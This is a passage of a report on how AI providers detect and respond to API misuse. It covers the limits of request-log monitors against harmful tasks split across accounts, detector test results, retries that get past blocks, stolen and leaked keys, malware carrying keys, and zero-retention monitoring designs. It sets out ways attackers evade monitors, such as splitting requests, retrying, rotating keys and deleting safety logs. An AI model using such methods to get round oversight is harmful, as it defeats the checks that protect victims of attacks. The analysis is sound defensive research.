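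Suppose one account asks for A, a second for B and a third for C. The accounts may belong to three strangers with harmless projects, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The wording, timing and account details in the provider's log could be identical in both cases, so a monitor working from that log must make the same decisions, or at least make them with the same probabilities. Allowing all three requests does no harm in the first case but gives the attacker the whole program in the second.

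More analysis of the same log can't separate the two cases. A provider could add embeddings, probe scores or a second language model's assessment, but it would compute all of them from the same information. Real logs often contain clues that link accounts, such as shared payment cards, and the study's model allows a monitor to use them. The study's results apply to attackers who leave no such clues.

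### The price of blocking blindly

The provider can still stop the attack by blocking all requests for any one component, but this also turns away honest users. Suppose 40 honest people ask for A, 25 for B and 10 for C, and the attacker asks for each once. Blocking C affects the fewest honest people. The monitor can't tell which of the 11 requests for C is the attacker's, so the provider has to block them all, including the ten from honest people.

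If the provider is willing to block only one honest request on average, it can block all 11 requests for C with a probability of 10% and otherwise allow everything. The attacker then succeeds 90% of the time. The study proves that no monitor can do better under these conditions, and gives the general formula:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of legitimate requests for the components that the monitor blocks in one attack campaign. Each protected task has a component with the fewest legitimate requests, and D is the sum of those request counts across all the tasks. The example has one task, so D is 10. The formula gives the success rate for the least protected task. It assumes that the attacker tries each component once and that the provider cannot distinguish the attacker's request from legitimate requests for the same component.

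The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. To stop a task with probability r, a monitor must have that probability of blocking the attacker's request for at least one component. Legitimate requests for that component look the same, so the monitor must block them equally often. For each task, it therefore blocks on average at least r times the number of legitimate requests for the component that has the fewest. Adding this up over all the tasks gives r × D. A monitor can achieve exactly that minimum by making one random choice for the whole campaign, blocking the component with the fewest legitimate requests in every task with probability r and otherwise blocking nothing.

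The researchers' main data set has 91 harmful tasks with a total of 365 components, and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same components. D is 1,998, or about 22 requests per task. With a budget of 1%, the monitor can block about 114 legitimate requests, so attack success is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%.

| Legitimate requests blocked | Lowest possible attack success |
|---|---|
| 1% (about 114) | 94% |
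| 5% (about 570) | 71% |
| 10% (about 1,139) | 43% |
| 17.5% (1,998) | 0% |

A provider that cared about the average task instead of the least protected one could do somewhat better by first stopping the tasks that require blocking the fewest legitimate requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way would block 2.2% of the legitimate requests, about half of what the formula requires to stop every task a quarter of the time.

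These percentages cover only requests for the 365 components. If such requests made up 1% of all legitimate traffic, full protection would block less than 0.2% of that traffic. Some providers might accept that, given how many harmless requests Anthropic chose to block when it launched Fable 5. But the same people would be blocked repeatedly, because their work needs these components. The number of legitimate requests blocked would also grow as the provider added more tasks to the list, since the components are pieces of ordinary software.

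### Why regular customers help

If the honest requests come from customers the provider recognises, the monitor can stop the attacker while blocking far fewer of them. Suppose one software company sends all ten honest requests for C from the same account, while the attacker uses a new one. The monitor can block the first request for C from any account it hasn't seen before and allow the company's later requests. It then stops the attacker and blocks one honest request instead of ten.

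If each component has a stable group of customers, full protection against a single attempt requires blocking about 0.8% of the legitimate requests in the study's data, or one for each of the 91 tasks. If every legitimate request comes from a new account, the share rises to 17.5%. Real customers would fall between these two cases. Across 800 random groupings, a rule based on new accounts that could block at most 1% of legitimate requests left the attacker with a median success rate of 80%. The rate ranged from 36% to 91% in the middle 90% of groupings.

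This defence relies on the attacker being a new customer. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys, so the requests would have appeared to come from existing customers, some perhaps well established.

Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. To stop an attacker who keeps trying, the monitor has to keep blocking, so it will also keep blocking an honest customer who retries after a wrongful block. With stable customers and a 1% budget, the best possible monitor stops all attacks limited to one attempt, but 37% succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

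Part of this decline comes from the study counting each blocked request separately, so a customer whose sixteen attempts all fail counts as sixteen blocked requests. If the provider instead counts customers who never get an answer, the theoretical limit is the same for any number of attempts.

The detectors that the researchers tested had a more basic weakness. They often allowed a second request for something they had just blocked. In one test, single attempts succeeded about 9% of the time against one detector and about 0% against another, but one retry raised both rates to about 99%. Each decision to block or allow a request also gives the attacker information about the monitor, while the provider doesn't learn whether it has stopped an attacker or a legitimate customer.

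### Ten policies under two caps

The researchers compared ten policies, including one that blocked nothing. A usable policy could block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the protected components and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They set the thresholds on separate data, so some policies exceeded the caps in the test. In these results, the attacker had one attempt per component.

| Policy | Attack success | Legitimate requests for the same components blocked | Within both caps? |
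|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a ready-made safety model | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering monitor, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Language model reading a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Language model given descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | No |
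| Language model reading a list of what each request provides | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching requests to known components | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
| Exact record of the components released to all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | No |

The best usable policy therefore stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. On eleven groups of tasks new to the detectors, every policy that stayed within the caps let through at least 99% of attacks. The running-summary policy let through only 2.5% of attacks on those tasks but blocked 65% of the legitimate requests.

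Some of these policies might do better with more effort. All four that relied on a language model's judgment, including the clustering monitor, used a small 2-billion-parameter model, which is much less capable than the models a large provider could use on suspicious cases. TwinGate may also have done worse because the requests were unfamiliar. The examples in its own paper are one-sentence questions, while the typical request here ran to more than 1,300 tokens, and the adapted version initially read only the first 64. Letting it read more helped it recognise the components but still produced no usable setting.

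The exact record is more informative because it required no interpretation. The researchers entered the component each request would provide, and the system blocked any request that would complete a task. This stopped every attack but also blocked 22.3% of legitimate requests, because the components for a task often came from unrelated honest users. With a separate record for each account, the system blocked no requests and every attack succeeded. A monitor that also had data on who was combining the answers would stop every attack without blocking any legitimate requests.

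### How close is this to a real attack?

The study began with 500 synthetic programming tasks that ran only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Language models also wrote the legitimate requests, so the totals of 1,998 and 11,393 describe the test set rather than real customers' requests.

That matters because the share of legitimate requests lost to protection depends on the least popular component of each task. If all 365 components had been equally popular, full protection would have meant losing 25% of the legitimate requests. The loss would have been close to zero if each task had needed something that almost nobody else wanted. The main data set excluded such cases because the researchers kept only tasks with at least ten working legitimate requests for every component. The 17.5% figure could therefore be far too high for some real attacks, although a provider could exploit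 a rare component only if it knew in advance which one to watch.

The researchers also assumed that attack requests look like legitimate ones. They treated each request for a component in turn as the attacker's, without changing anything the monitor could see. This is a fair way to find out what follows if the requests look alike, but it can't show how often they do.

Real break-ins probably leave more clues than the tasks in the study, whose functions could be written separately and in any order. An intruder usually needs the result of one step to plan the next. If an AI agent is doing the work, the provider can see those results, along with details such as the names of the victim's machines. Brown and colleagues' monitor found attacks because related pieces still resembled each other. An attacker can remove some of these clues, but this takes effort and may make the model less useful.

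### What gets around the limit

A provider can overcome this limit by obtaining evidence from outside the request log or by changing what an attacker can do. Reliable identity verification would let it link requests for A, B and C from three accounts to one person, but wouldn't reveal that three verified people were working together. Identity checks also reduce customers' privacy and exclude some honest people.

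Making new accounts expensive discourages both splitting and retrying, but the price would have to be high to stop a small attack. On the unseen tasks, an attack that used a new identity for every request needed about 3.5 identities on average when nothing was blocked, and no more than about 5.4 against any of the defences, even with up to five attempts per component. At $20 per identity, the attack would cost between about $70 and $110, which would matter little to an extortion gang but much more to a person trying thousands of tasks.

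The provider can also see how the answers are used if it runs the code in its own sandbox. There it may see the attacker combine the components, and it can stop the program before it does any damage. It can also limit which systems the code can reach. Neither measure helps if the attacker copies the three answers to a private computer and runs the finished program there.

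## What happens after misuse is found?

After detecting signs of misuse, a provider still has to decide how to respond, often before it knows whether the account holder is an attacker, a victim of theft or an honest customer doing unusual work.

### From a blocked reply to a ban

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | One request looks dangerous | The attacker can reword it and try again |
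| Pass the request to a weaker model | The request is suspicious but may well be honest | The weaker model may still help an attacker |
| Throttle (limit the rate of requests) | Activity is unusual and investigators need time | Slows honest customers who have a sudden rush of work |
| Demand identity verification | The provider doubts that the account holder is genuine | Costs privacy and excludes some honest people |
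| Suspend the account | The evidence is strong, but the customer may have an explanation | Stops an honest business if the evidence is misleading |
| Ban the account | Investigators are confident that the account holder is the attacker | The attacker may open another |
| Revoke the key | The key has leaked, or a thief is using it | Stops the owner's software too |
| Tell the owner | The owner is probably a victim | Warns the attacker if the owner is the attacker |

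Providers often use several of these measures in turn. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes the sequence for its Azure OpenAI service. Filters block individual replies. If human reviewers later confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. It may not offer that chance when the abuse is severe or recurring.

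Only blocking replies can help a persistent attacker. The software in the Microsoft case reported when the filter had rejected a prompt, and Microsoft alleges that this helped users find ways around the filter. Providers therefore have reason to escalate when a customer keeps triggering blocks, even though some of these customers will be honest security testers.

### A stolen key has two users

An attacker's own account usually has no legitimate traffic, so the provider can close it as soon as it is confident of the misuse. When an attacker steals a key, the owner's software still uses it, so revoking the key cuts off the owner as well as the attacker. The owner then has to create a new key and install it in every program that used the old one.

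If this took the chatbot company from the earlier example three hours, about 5,000 of its 40,000 daily customer requests would go unanswered. Proof, a company that issues API keys to businesses, advises customers to create the replacement before revoking the leaked key. That avoids the outage, but the thief can keep using the leaked key until the new one is in place. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends separate keys for development, testing and live services, so that the owner can disable one without stopping the others.

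The provider may also be unsure whether the account's owner is a victim of theft. Banning the account may punish a victim, but writing to the owner first may warn an attacker.

A customer's past usage can help show whether someone else used their key. In *[API Billing] Key leak + $650 third-party Opus usage Fin can't escalate*, a developer described accidentally publishing a Claude key in a web app. The app used only Sonnet and Haiku, two of Anthropic's smaller models. Within 48 hours, somebody had run up about $650 of charges on the larger Opus models, partly in bursts after midnight.

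### How a leaked key gets cancelled

Developers often leak keys by leaving them in code that they publish. Since August 2024, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, has searched public code for Anthropic's keys and forwarded any it finds to the company, as GitHub (2024) announced. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* sets out how such arrangements work:

1. The provider gives GitHub a pattern that matches its keys. GitHub recommends that keys have a distinctive prefix, a random part and a 32-bit checksum, which is a short code calculated from the rest of the key. A random string would have the right checksum only about once in 4.3 billion tries, so false matches should be rare.
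2. GitHub searches public code and software packages, as well as comments, discussions and wikis.
3. When it finds a match, it sends the provider the key and, in most cases, the address of the page where the key appeared. It signs the message so that the provider can check where it came from.
4. The provider checks that the key is real, then decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the choice depends on the risks. Anthropic deactivates the key automatically and emails the owner.
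5. The owner creates a new key and installs it.

If the code is private, GitHub alerts the people who run the project instead of the provider, and only if they have turned scanning on. Owners can also cancel leaked keys automatically. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* describes a tool that uses an organisation's administrator key to find and deactivate a leaked key.

Other leaked keys are found in finished software. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein describes a search for AI keys on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. The researchers found 647 keys, about 62% of them for Google's Gemini, and tested each one without sending a prompt. Only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys in recently uploaded files. Fishbein infers that AI companies scan VirusTotal and revoke the keys they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old,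 so some keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners.

Cancelling a leaked key can take much longer when a researcher reports the leak and the company disputes that there is a problem. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, reported exposed Google keys on 21 November 2025. Developers had long put keys for services such as Maps in public websites and apps, and some of those keys now also worked for Gemini. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* attributes part of the problem to a default setting that let new keys use every service enabled in a project.

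Google at first replied that this behaviour was intended. On 2 December it reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of 2,863 keys. By 12 December, three weeks after the report, it had begun blocking exposed keys from Gemini. This is less disruptive than revoking the keys, because a website that uses one to display a map should still be able to do so.

United Nations University reported that, as of February 2026, Google had not confirmed a plan to notify every affected key owner. Owners need to know even after the provider has blocked a key, because a thief may already have used it to read their data. ThaiCERT quotes researcher Joe Leon, who warned that someone with a valid key could access uploaded files as well as run up charges.

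Coordination is harder when several companies issued the credentials. Anthropic can deactivate its own keys, but customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, where Amazon issues the credentials. Microsoft issues the keys for OpenAI models on Azure. Some companies keep keys for several providers in a single gateway, a program that passes each request to the chosen model. Fishbein found gateways open to the internet with working keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one provider cancels its key, a thief with access to such a gateway can switch to another provider's model. Only the gateway's owner is likely to know which companies need to act.

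### What each hour of delay costs

A simple model shows why both finding and cancelling a stolen key quickly matter:

harm = r × (d + v)

Here r is the attacker's rate of work, d is the delay from first misuse to detection, and v is the delay from detection to revocation. A campaign by GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that broke into an AI vendor, suggests a realistic value for r. According to Anthropic, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, or about 7.5 a day. Suppose an intruder works at that pace with one stolen key.

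| Delay to detection | Delay to revocation | Companies attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 24 hours | about 23 |
| 48 hours | 1 hour | about 15 |
| 12 hours | 24 hours | about 11 |
| 12 hours | 1 hour | about 4 |

Throttling reduces r, so halving the intruder's pace would halve these numbers. In the model, keeping the chatbot company's old key active for three hours while the company installs a new one avoids 5,000 unanswered requests but lets the intruder attack about one more company.

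The model treats every hour as equally harmful, but in real attacks some hours do more harm than others. In one ShinyHunters case, Anthropic saw the attackers go from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Cancelling the attackers' AI access the next day could have protected later victims but not that one. A leaked key does no harm if the provider revokes it before anyone misuses it. That is the main advantage of automatic scanning, although it can still be too slow. Thieves tried the decoy cloud credentials described earlier within ten seconds of stealing them.

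Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, used one stolen AI key for three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. Anthropic does not say how much of the three weeks passed before anyone noticed the misuse, or how long it then took to revoke the key. If most of that time passed before anyone noticed, revoking the key a day sooner would have shortened the misuse by only about 5%.

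### When the thief has another key

Revoking a stolen API key does little to stop misuse if the thief has others. In July 2024, a security team at Microsoft learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but soon saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board.

In the model, a thief who uses ten keys one after another, each for 13 hours, has 130 hours to work. At 7.5 companies a day, that is enough time to attack about 41 companies, compared with about four using a single key. GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist, kept a campaign going for a month by rotating stolen keys. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets, which gave it a larger supply of credentials.

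Microsoft has said that the group it sued collected credentials from public sources, but it admits in its complaint that it does not know exactly how the group got all the keys, which makes the supply hard to cut off.

Replacing a stolen key doesn't stop a thief who can steal the new one the same way. Anthropic describes a criminal who set up websites offering cheap access to AI models. Visitors who installed the sites' software got malware that collected their API keys and session tokens. When a victim's credentials were reset, the malware stole the new ones from the same computer. GTG-50021, the fake Claude reseller described earlier, ran a similar scheme. Victims need to remove the malware from their computers before they create new keys.

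The same problem arises in automated systems. GTG-50020 planted malicious instructions in a sandbox that an AI vendor used to evaluate models, and obtained the keys stored there, including production keys (those that run live services) for several AI providers. Until the vendor fixed the sandbox, any new keys it put there would have been just as vulnerable. The group then repeated one successful method against the thirty AI companies, with small changes for each. Its stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt failed.

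Intruders can also create new credentials. The ShinyHunters affiliates made new cloud keys and forged login sessions inside victims' systems so that they would keep access after the victims replaced the stolen credentials. Even if intruders don't do this, one key can lead them to others. Truffle Security's *API worms are here, and they're not going anywhere* describes a chain in which a key found on GitHub opens a company's file storage, which contains a key to its support tickets, which contain other companies' keys. Truffle Security sells tools for finding such keys, so it benefits from alarm about them, but Anthropic saw the affiliates use one working credential to find more in much the same way.

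After data is stolen from an infected computer, owners need to end every open session as well as replace their API keys, because a stolen session token lets a thief skip both the password and any second login check. Kirk reports that one batch of stolen data, posted on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026, came from 5,871 infected computers. It contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys.

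### Microsoft goes to court

When revoking access wasn't enough, Microsoft sued the people supplying it. It filed the case against ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company gather evidence about who ran the operation and how they made money from it.

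In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. The software sent each user's request through a proxy that attached a stolen Azure key, so Microsoft's systems treated it as coming from a paying customer. Microsoft alleges that the group produced thousands of harmful images this way.

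Microsoft's lawsuit had effects that revoking keys could not have had. Members of the group argued about who had exposed whom, and several people Microsoft suspects of belonging to it emailed the company's lawyers to blame others. A single proxy had more than 3,500 users, according to one message. Some members also published the lawyers' personal details.

This reaction is good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the group. Microsoft also presents it as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but it is weak evidence on whether other thieves stopped. The case took about five months to reach a court, so legal action can't replace quick revocation. A court in Virginia can also seize a web address managed by an American company much more easily than it can stop somebody in Iran.

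### Malware with a key inside

Some malware sends requests to a commercial AI model while running on a victim's computer, then acts on the replies. This malware is harder to recognise because it can write new code for each computer, but it depends on access to the model.

Much LLM-enabled malware carries its API keys and prompts in its own files, according to Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. In a year-long search of VirusTotal, their team at the security company SentinelOne found more than 6,000 different keys in over 7,000 files. Most were leaks from harmless software, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key in a file is weak evidence of malware. The team therefore also searched for built-in prompts and used small language models to judge whether they were malicious. This led them to MalTerminal,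 which may be the earliest known LLM-enabled malware.

If every copy of a malicious program uses the same API key, revoking that key cuts off every copy from the model at once, including those on computers whose owners don't know they are infected. If the criminals opened the account themselves, no honest customer loses service.

Revoking a key may not stop malware for long, because the criminals can release a version with a new key or build in spares. Fishbein discusses LameHug, malware that used a model through the AI platform Hugging Face, where opening a free account doesn't require a payment card. It is not clear from Fishbein's account whether LameHug carried a key or obtained one while running. If malware can obtain its own keys, revocation may interrupt it only briefly. Malware that uses an unprotected model on somebody else's server may not need a key.

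### Checking who customers are

Identity checks can make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. Without them, opening a new account can be very easy. Fishbein found several AI services that give free access to anyone with a disposable email address. Other businesses accept cryptocurrency from buyers without checking their identity and fund ordinary AI accounts for them. The provider can ban such an account, but it has no name that would help it identify the buyer.

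The checks burden honest customers. Some lack suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Those who comply have to trust the company with sensitive records that thieves want. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, stole hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from one technology company.

Determined criminals can get through the checks too. GTG-50020 did so at online exchanges and marketplaces, though Anthropic does not report that it did so at AI companies. The group automated sign-ups, including some identity-verification steps, and stockpiled the accounts. It also lured people to imitation verification sites that relayed their answers to the real service. The victims passed the checks with their own genuine documents, and the group then took over their verified sessions.

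Attackers who use stolen keys bypass customer checks. Microsoft already limited Azure OpenAI to customers who met its eligibility criteria, but Storm-2139 used keys stolen from those customers.

Kirk recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device or in a password manager, because they are hard to create in bulk. Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, but fraudsters may not have needed to defeat passkeys, since many services don't require them.

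### Wrongful bans and appeals

In the invented example at the start of this report, two rounds of checks left about 94 offensive sessions and 100 legitimate ones flagged. If each session came from a different account and the provider banned every account, more than half of the banned customers would be innocent. Many of them would be security testers, and an attacker could appeal by claiming to be one too.

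To tell a legitimate security tester from an attacker, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the API traffic, such as confirmation from the company whose systems the customer says it was testing. The provider also can't fully explain what triggered a ban without teaching attackers what to avoid, so an honest customer may have to answer an accusation it only partly understands.

Microsoft usually hears a customer's explanation before suspending them, which spares honest businesses an interruption but also gives attackers time. With a week's notice, the intruder in the model could attack about 52 more companies unless the provider blocked the dangerous requests in the meantime. Notice therefore suits ambiguous cases better than a break-in that is clearly under way.

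Customers can struggle to regain normal service even after fixing a leak. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer wrote on Google's forum that the company had restricted an account after a Gemini key leaked. The developer had deleted the key but still couldn't create standard keys or new projects, and testers were due to start using the app that day.

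The developer with the $650 bill had also revoked the leaked key, but was still trying to reach a person at Anthropic. After seven exchanges, the company's AI support agent confirmed that it could not pass the case to a human. These are two customers' own accounts, so they don't show how common such problems are. The developer could keep working during the billing dispute, but a wrongly banned security firm would have to look for a human reviewer while its service was down.

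## Can a provider look for patterns without keeping customers' data?

A provider needs a record of what a customer sent to hear an appeal or to link requests over time. But customers with sensitive work, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, often insist on zero data retention. The provider can then screen each request as it arrives, but can't reread an earlier request in light of a later one.

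In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way around this conflict. Both methods leave the text in storage that the customer controls and let automated systems read it there. This gives customers much more control over their data, but it makes it harder to trace an attacker who uses several customers' accounts.

### What "zero" leaves behind

A provider may still keep some data under a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to its *API and data retention*, the company may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the agreement doesn't cover some features. Batch jobs, for instance, are held for 29 days.

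A provider can do some monitoring over time by keeping only the classifier results. A customer who triggers the malware classifier forty times in one night stands out even if nobody kept the requests. But a harmful task split across several requests may never trigger a classifier, so finding it usually requires the text of those requests.

### From June to November

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. Customers could keep zero retention for older models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or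 the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic gives two kinds of misuse as reasons for the rule. One is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation had a 1% chance, at least one of 300 would work about 95% of the time. This is the weaker reason for keeping text, because many of the failed attempts would probably leave classifier results behind. The text matters much more for the other kind, espionage and extortion campaigns, because their individual requests may all look ordinary.

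Regulated customers objected mainly to Anthropic holding their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that they understood the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Letting another company hold sensitive data meant notifying their own customers, reworking contracts and satisfying internal storage rules.

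In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention "essential" for catching attacks that span several requests.

On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said could find such attacks while preserving zero data retention. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

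Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. EFS was probably not a hurried reply, since Help Net Security reports that eight members of a financial-security group had spent months working on the question with Anthropic. The group includes the security chiefs of several large US banks.

Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default for its strongest models, including Fable 5.2, so it has only partly made the retreat from its rule that Willing (2026) described in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. But it also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention until EFS was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary arrangement to customers' internal business applications and allows the company to withdraw it, for instance after misuse.

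Anthropic made a large concession when it let some customers go without a stored record for months, because it had earlier called such a record essential for these models. Its real-time classifiers still applied, and large regulated firms may be unlikely to misuse the models themselves, but thieves can steal their API keys.

OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. The white paper is also out, and OpenAI refers customers to one of its appendices. EFS entered public beta in November, Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

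### How the two systems work

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) outlines Private Safety Processing, and Convective adds details from the company's implementation guide. For a customer with zero data retention, it works as follows:

1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each exchange separately, as before.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply. It writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
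3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the customer. The customer can investigate in its own records and choose whether to share any of them.

A customer can add its own encryption key, and OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt the records.

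OpenAI also has a version called Private Retention, in which it stores the encrypted text on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. With written notice, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers and use Private Retention instead. A zero-retention agreement therefore doesn't guarantee zero retention on every future model.

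EFS differs mainly in who receives the warning. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the public beta:

1. Prompts and replies go to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Google. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
2. Automated systems analyse them for patterns across requests. They look for misuse by people and for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.
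3. When the systems find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API, and investigates.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, runs the safeguards, including monitoring. All the data stays in the cloud company's environment.

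| | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Phased rollout since 22 September | Public beta since November |
| Location of the text | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| Text available for comparison | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of traffic |
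| Period | 30 days | Not given in Anthropic's announcement |
| Encryption keys | OpenAI's, with the option of adding the customer's | Customer's own |
| Who or what reads the text | Automated systems, and the customer | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company, and the customer |
| What the provider learns | Type of activity and severity | Unclear |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer | Customer |
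| Who can act on it | OpenAI and the customer | Customer; Anthropic's role is unclear |

Anthropic says that EFS doesn't change the models' behaviour, prices or rate limits. But with EFS's zero-retention setting, customers can't submit new batch jobs or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. Customers also pay their cloud company for the storage and for each time the monitor reads from it.

### How much the monitor can compare

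OpenAI's choice to store only some exchanges limits how much text its customers have to keep, but the system could miss a task split across several requests. Suppose an attacker requests A, B and C separately, no classifier refers any of them, and the sampling rule selects 10% of exchanges at random. The system would store all three only one time in 1,000, and at least two of them about 3% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the real sampling rate. The company could also sample some accounts more heavily than others, which would improve the odds of storing related requests together.

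The length of the record matters too. The three long key thefts described earlier lasted between three weeks and a month. A 30-day record would have covered nearly all of each, while a seven-day record would have covered a third or less. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular, only for "a meaningful period of time", and that it didn't give the length of the EFS window. Without that length, it is hard for customers to judge what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out.

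### Separate logs, one attacker

Separate storage makes misuse hardest to detect when one attacker uses several customers' keys. If the attacker requests A with a bank's key, B with a hospital's and C with a law firm's, each customer's log contains one harmless request. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare the three logs or information drawn from them.

An alert's type and severity are too coarse to link accounts used by the same attacker. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, and 100 of them trigger a medium-severity hacking alert in a given week. Those 100 customers form 4,950 pairs, and if one attacker is behind two of the alerts, type and severity don't show which pair it is. If each alert also included a fingerprint of the tools involved, and any two unrelated customers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, about five unrelated pairs would match in addition to the attacker's.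 An investigator could check that many.

The fingerprint would also reveal something about what each customer was doing. A provider could scramble it, but anyone who guessed the original could scramble the guess the same way and check whether the two matched. More useful comparisons between customers therefore reduce privacy somewhat.

Both companies say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither makes clear in its announcement whether that includes accounts at different organisations. They can still compare some records that contain no prompts or replies, such as network addresses and request times. But they mostly lose the ability to compare wording, tools and targets, which is the evidence that linked the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

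Amazon and Google run the safeguards for some Claude customers, which divides the text further. An attacker who used one key on Amazon's Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own platform would leave text with two operators.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some information. Gogia thinks the companies disagreed about how much raw text to keep alongside their signals, but that both approaches involve monitoring.

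### When the alert goes to the attacker

Alerting the customer works well when somebody has stolen its key, because the customer knows what its software should be doing and can recognise activity that isn't its own. A thief who has only the key shouldn't see the alert, unless that key can also retrieve Safety Cases.

A customer who is the attacker could learn from the alert which activity to disguise. OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI also receives a signal and can cut the customer off, though it can't read the text to check whether the signal is right. In its announcement, Anthropic says flags go "directly to the customer" but doesn't explain what it would do if the customer ignored them. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations, which should keep out many attackers who open their own accounts.

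An intruder inside an honest company is probably a more common danger than a bank that turns to hacking. An intruder who took over the company's cloud systems, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did to one victim, might be able to read the safety alerts, delete the stored text or block the monitor's access to it. OpenAI could at least tell from its index that a record had disappeared. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping the safety log in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

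### Can anyone verify that nobody reads the text?

Encryption protects the text in storage, but the monitor has to decrypt the text to read it. MindStudio, an AI software company, therefore argues that the term "zero data retention" overstates how far EFS separates the data from Anthropic, whose systems still have permission to read it.

Customers have some ways to check. Anthropic says that each time it uses a customer-managed key, the customer's cloud provider records the operation in its audit logs. A customer could notice if Anthropic used the key far more than usual one weekend, but the logs wouldn't show whether a person read the decrypted text or only a program processed it.

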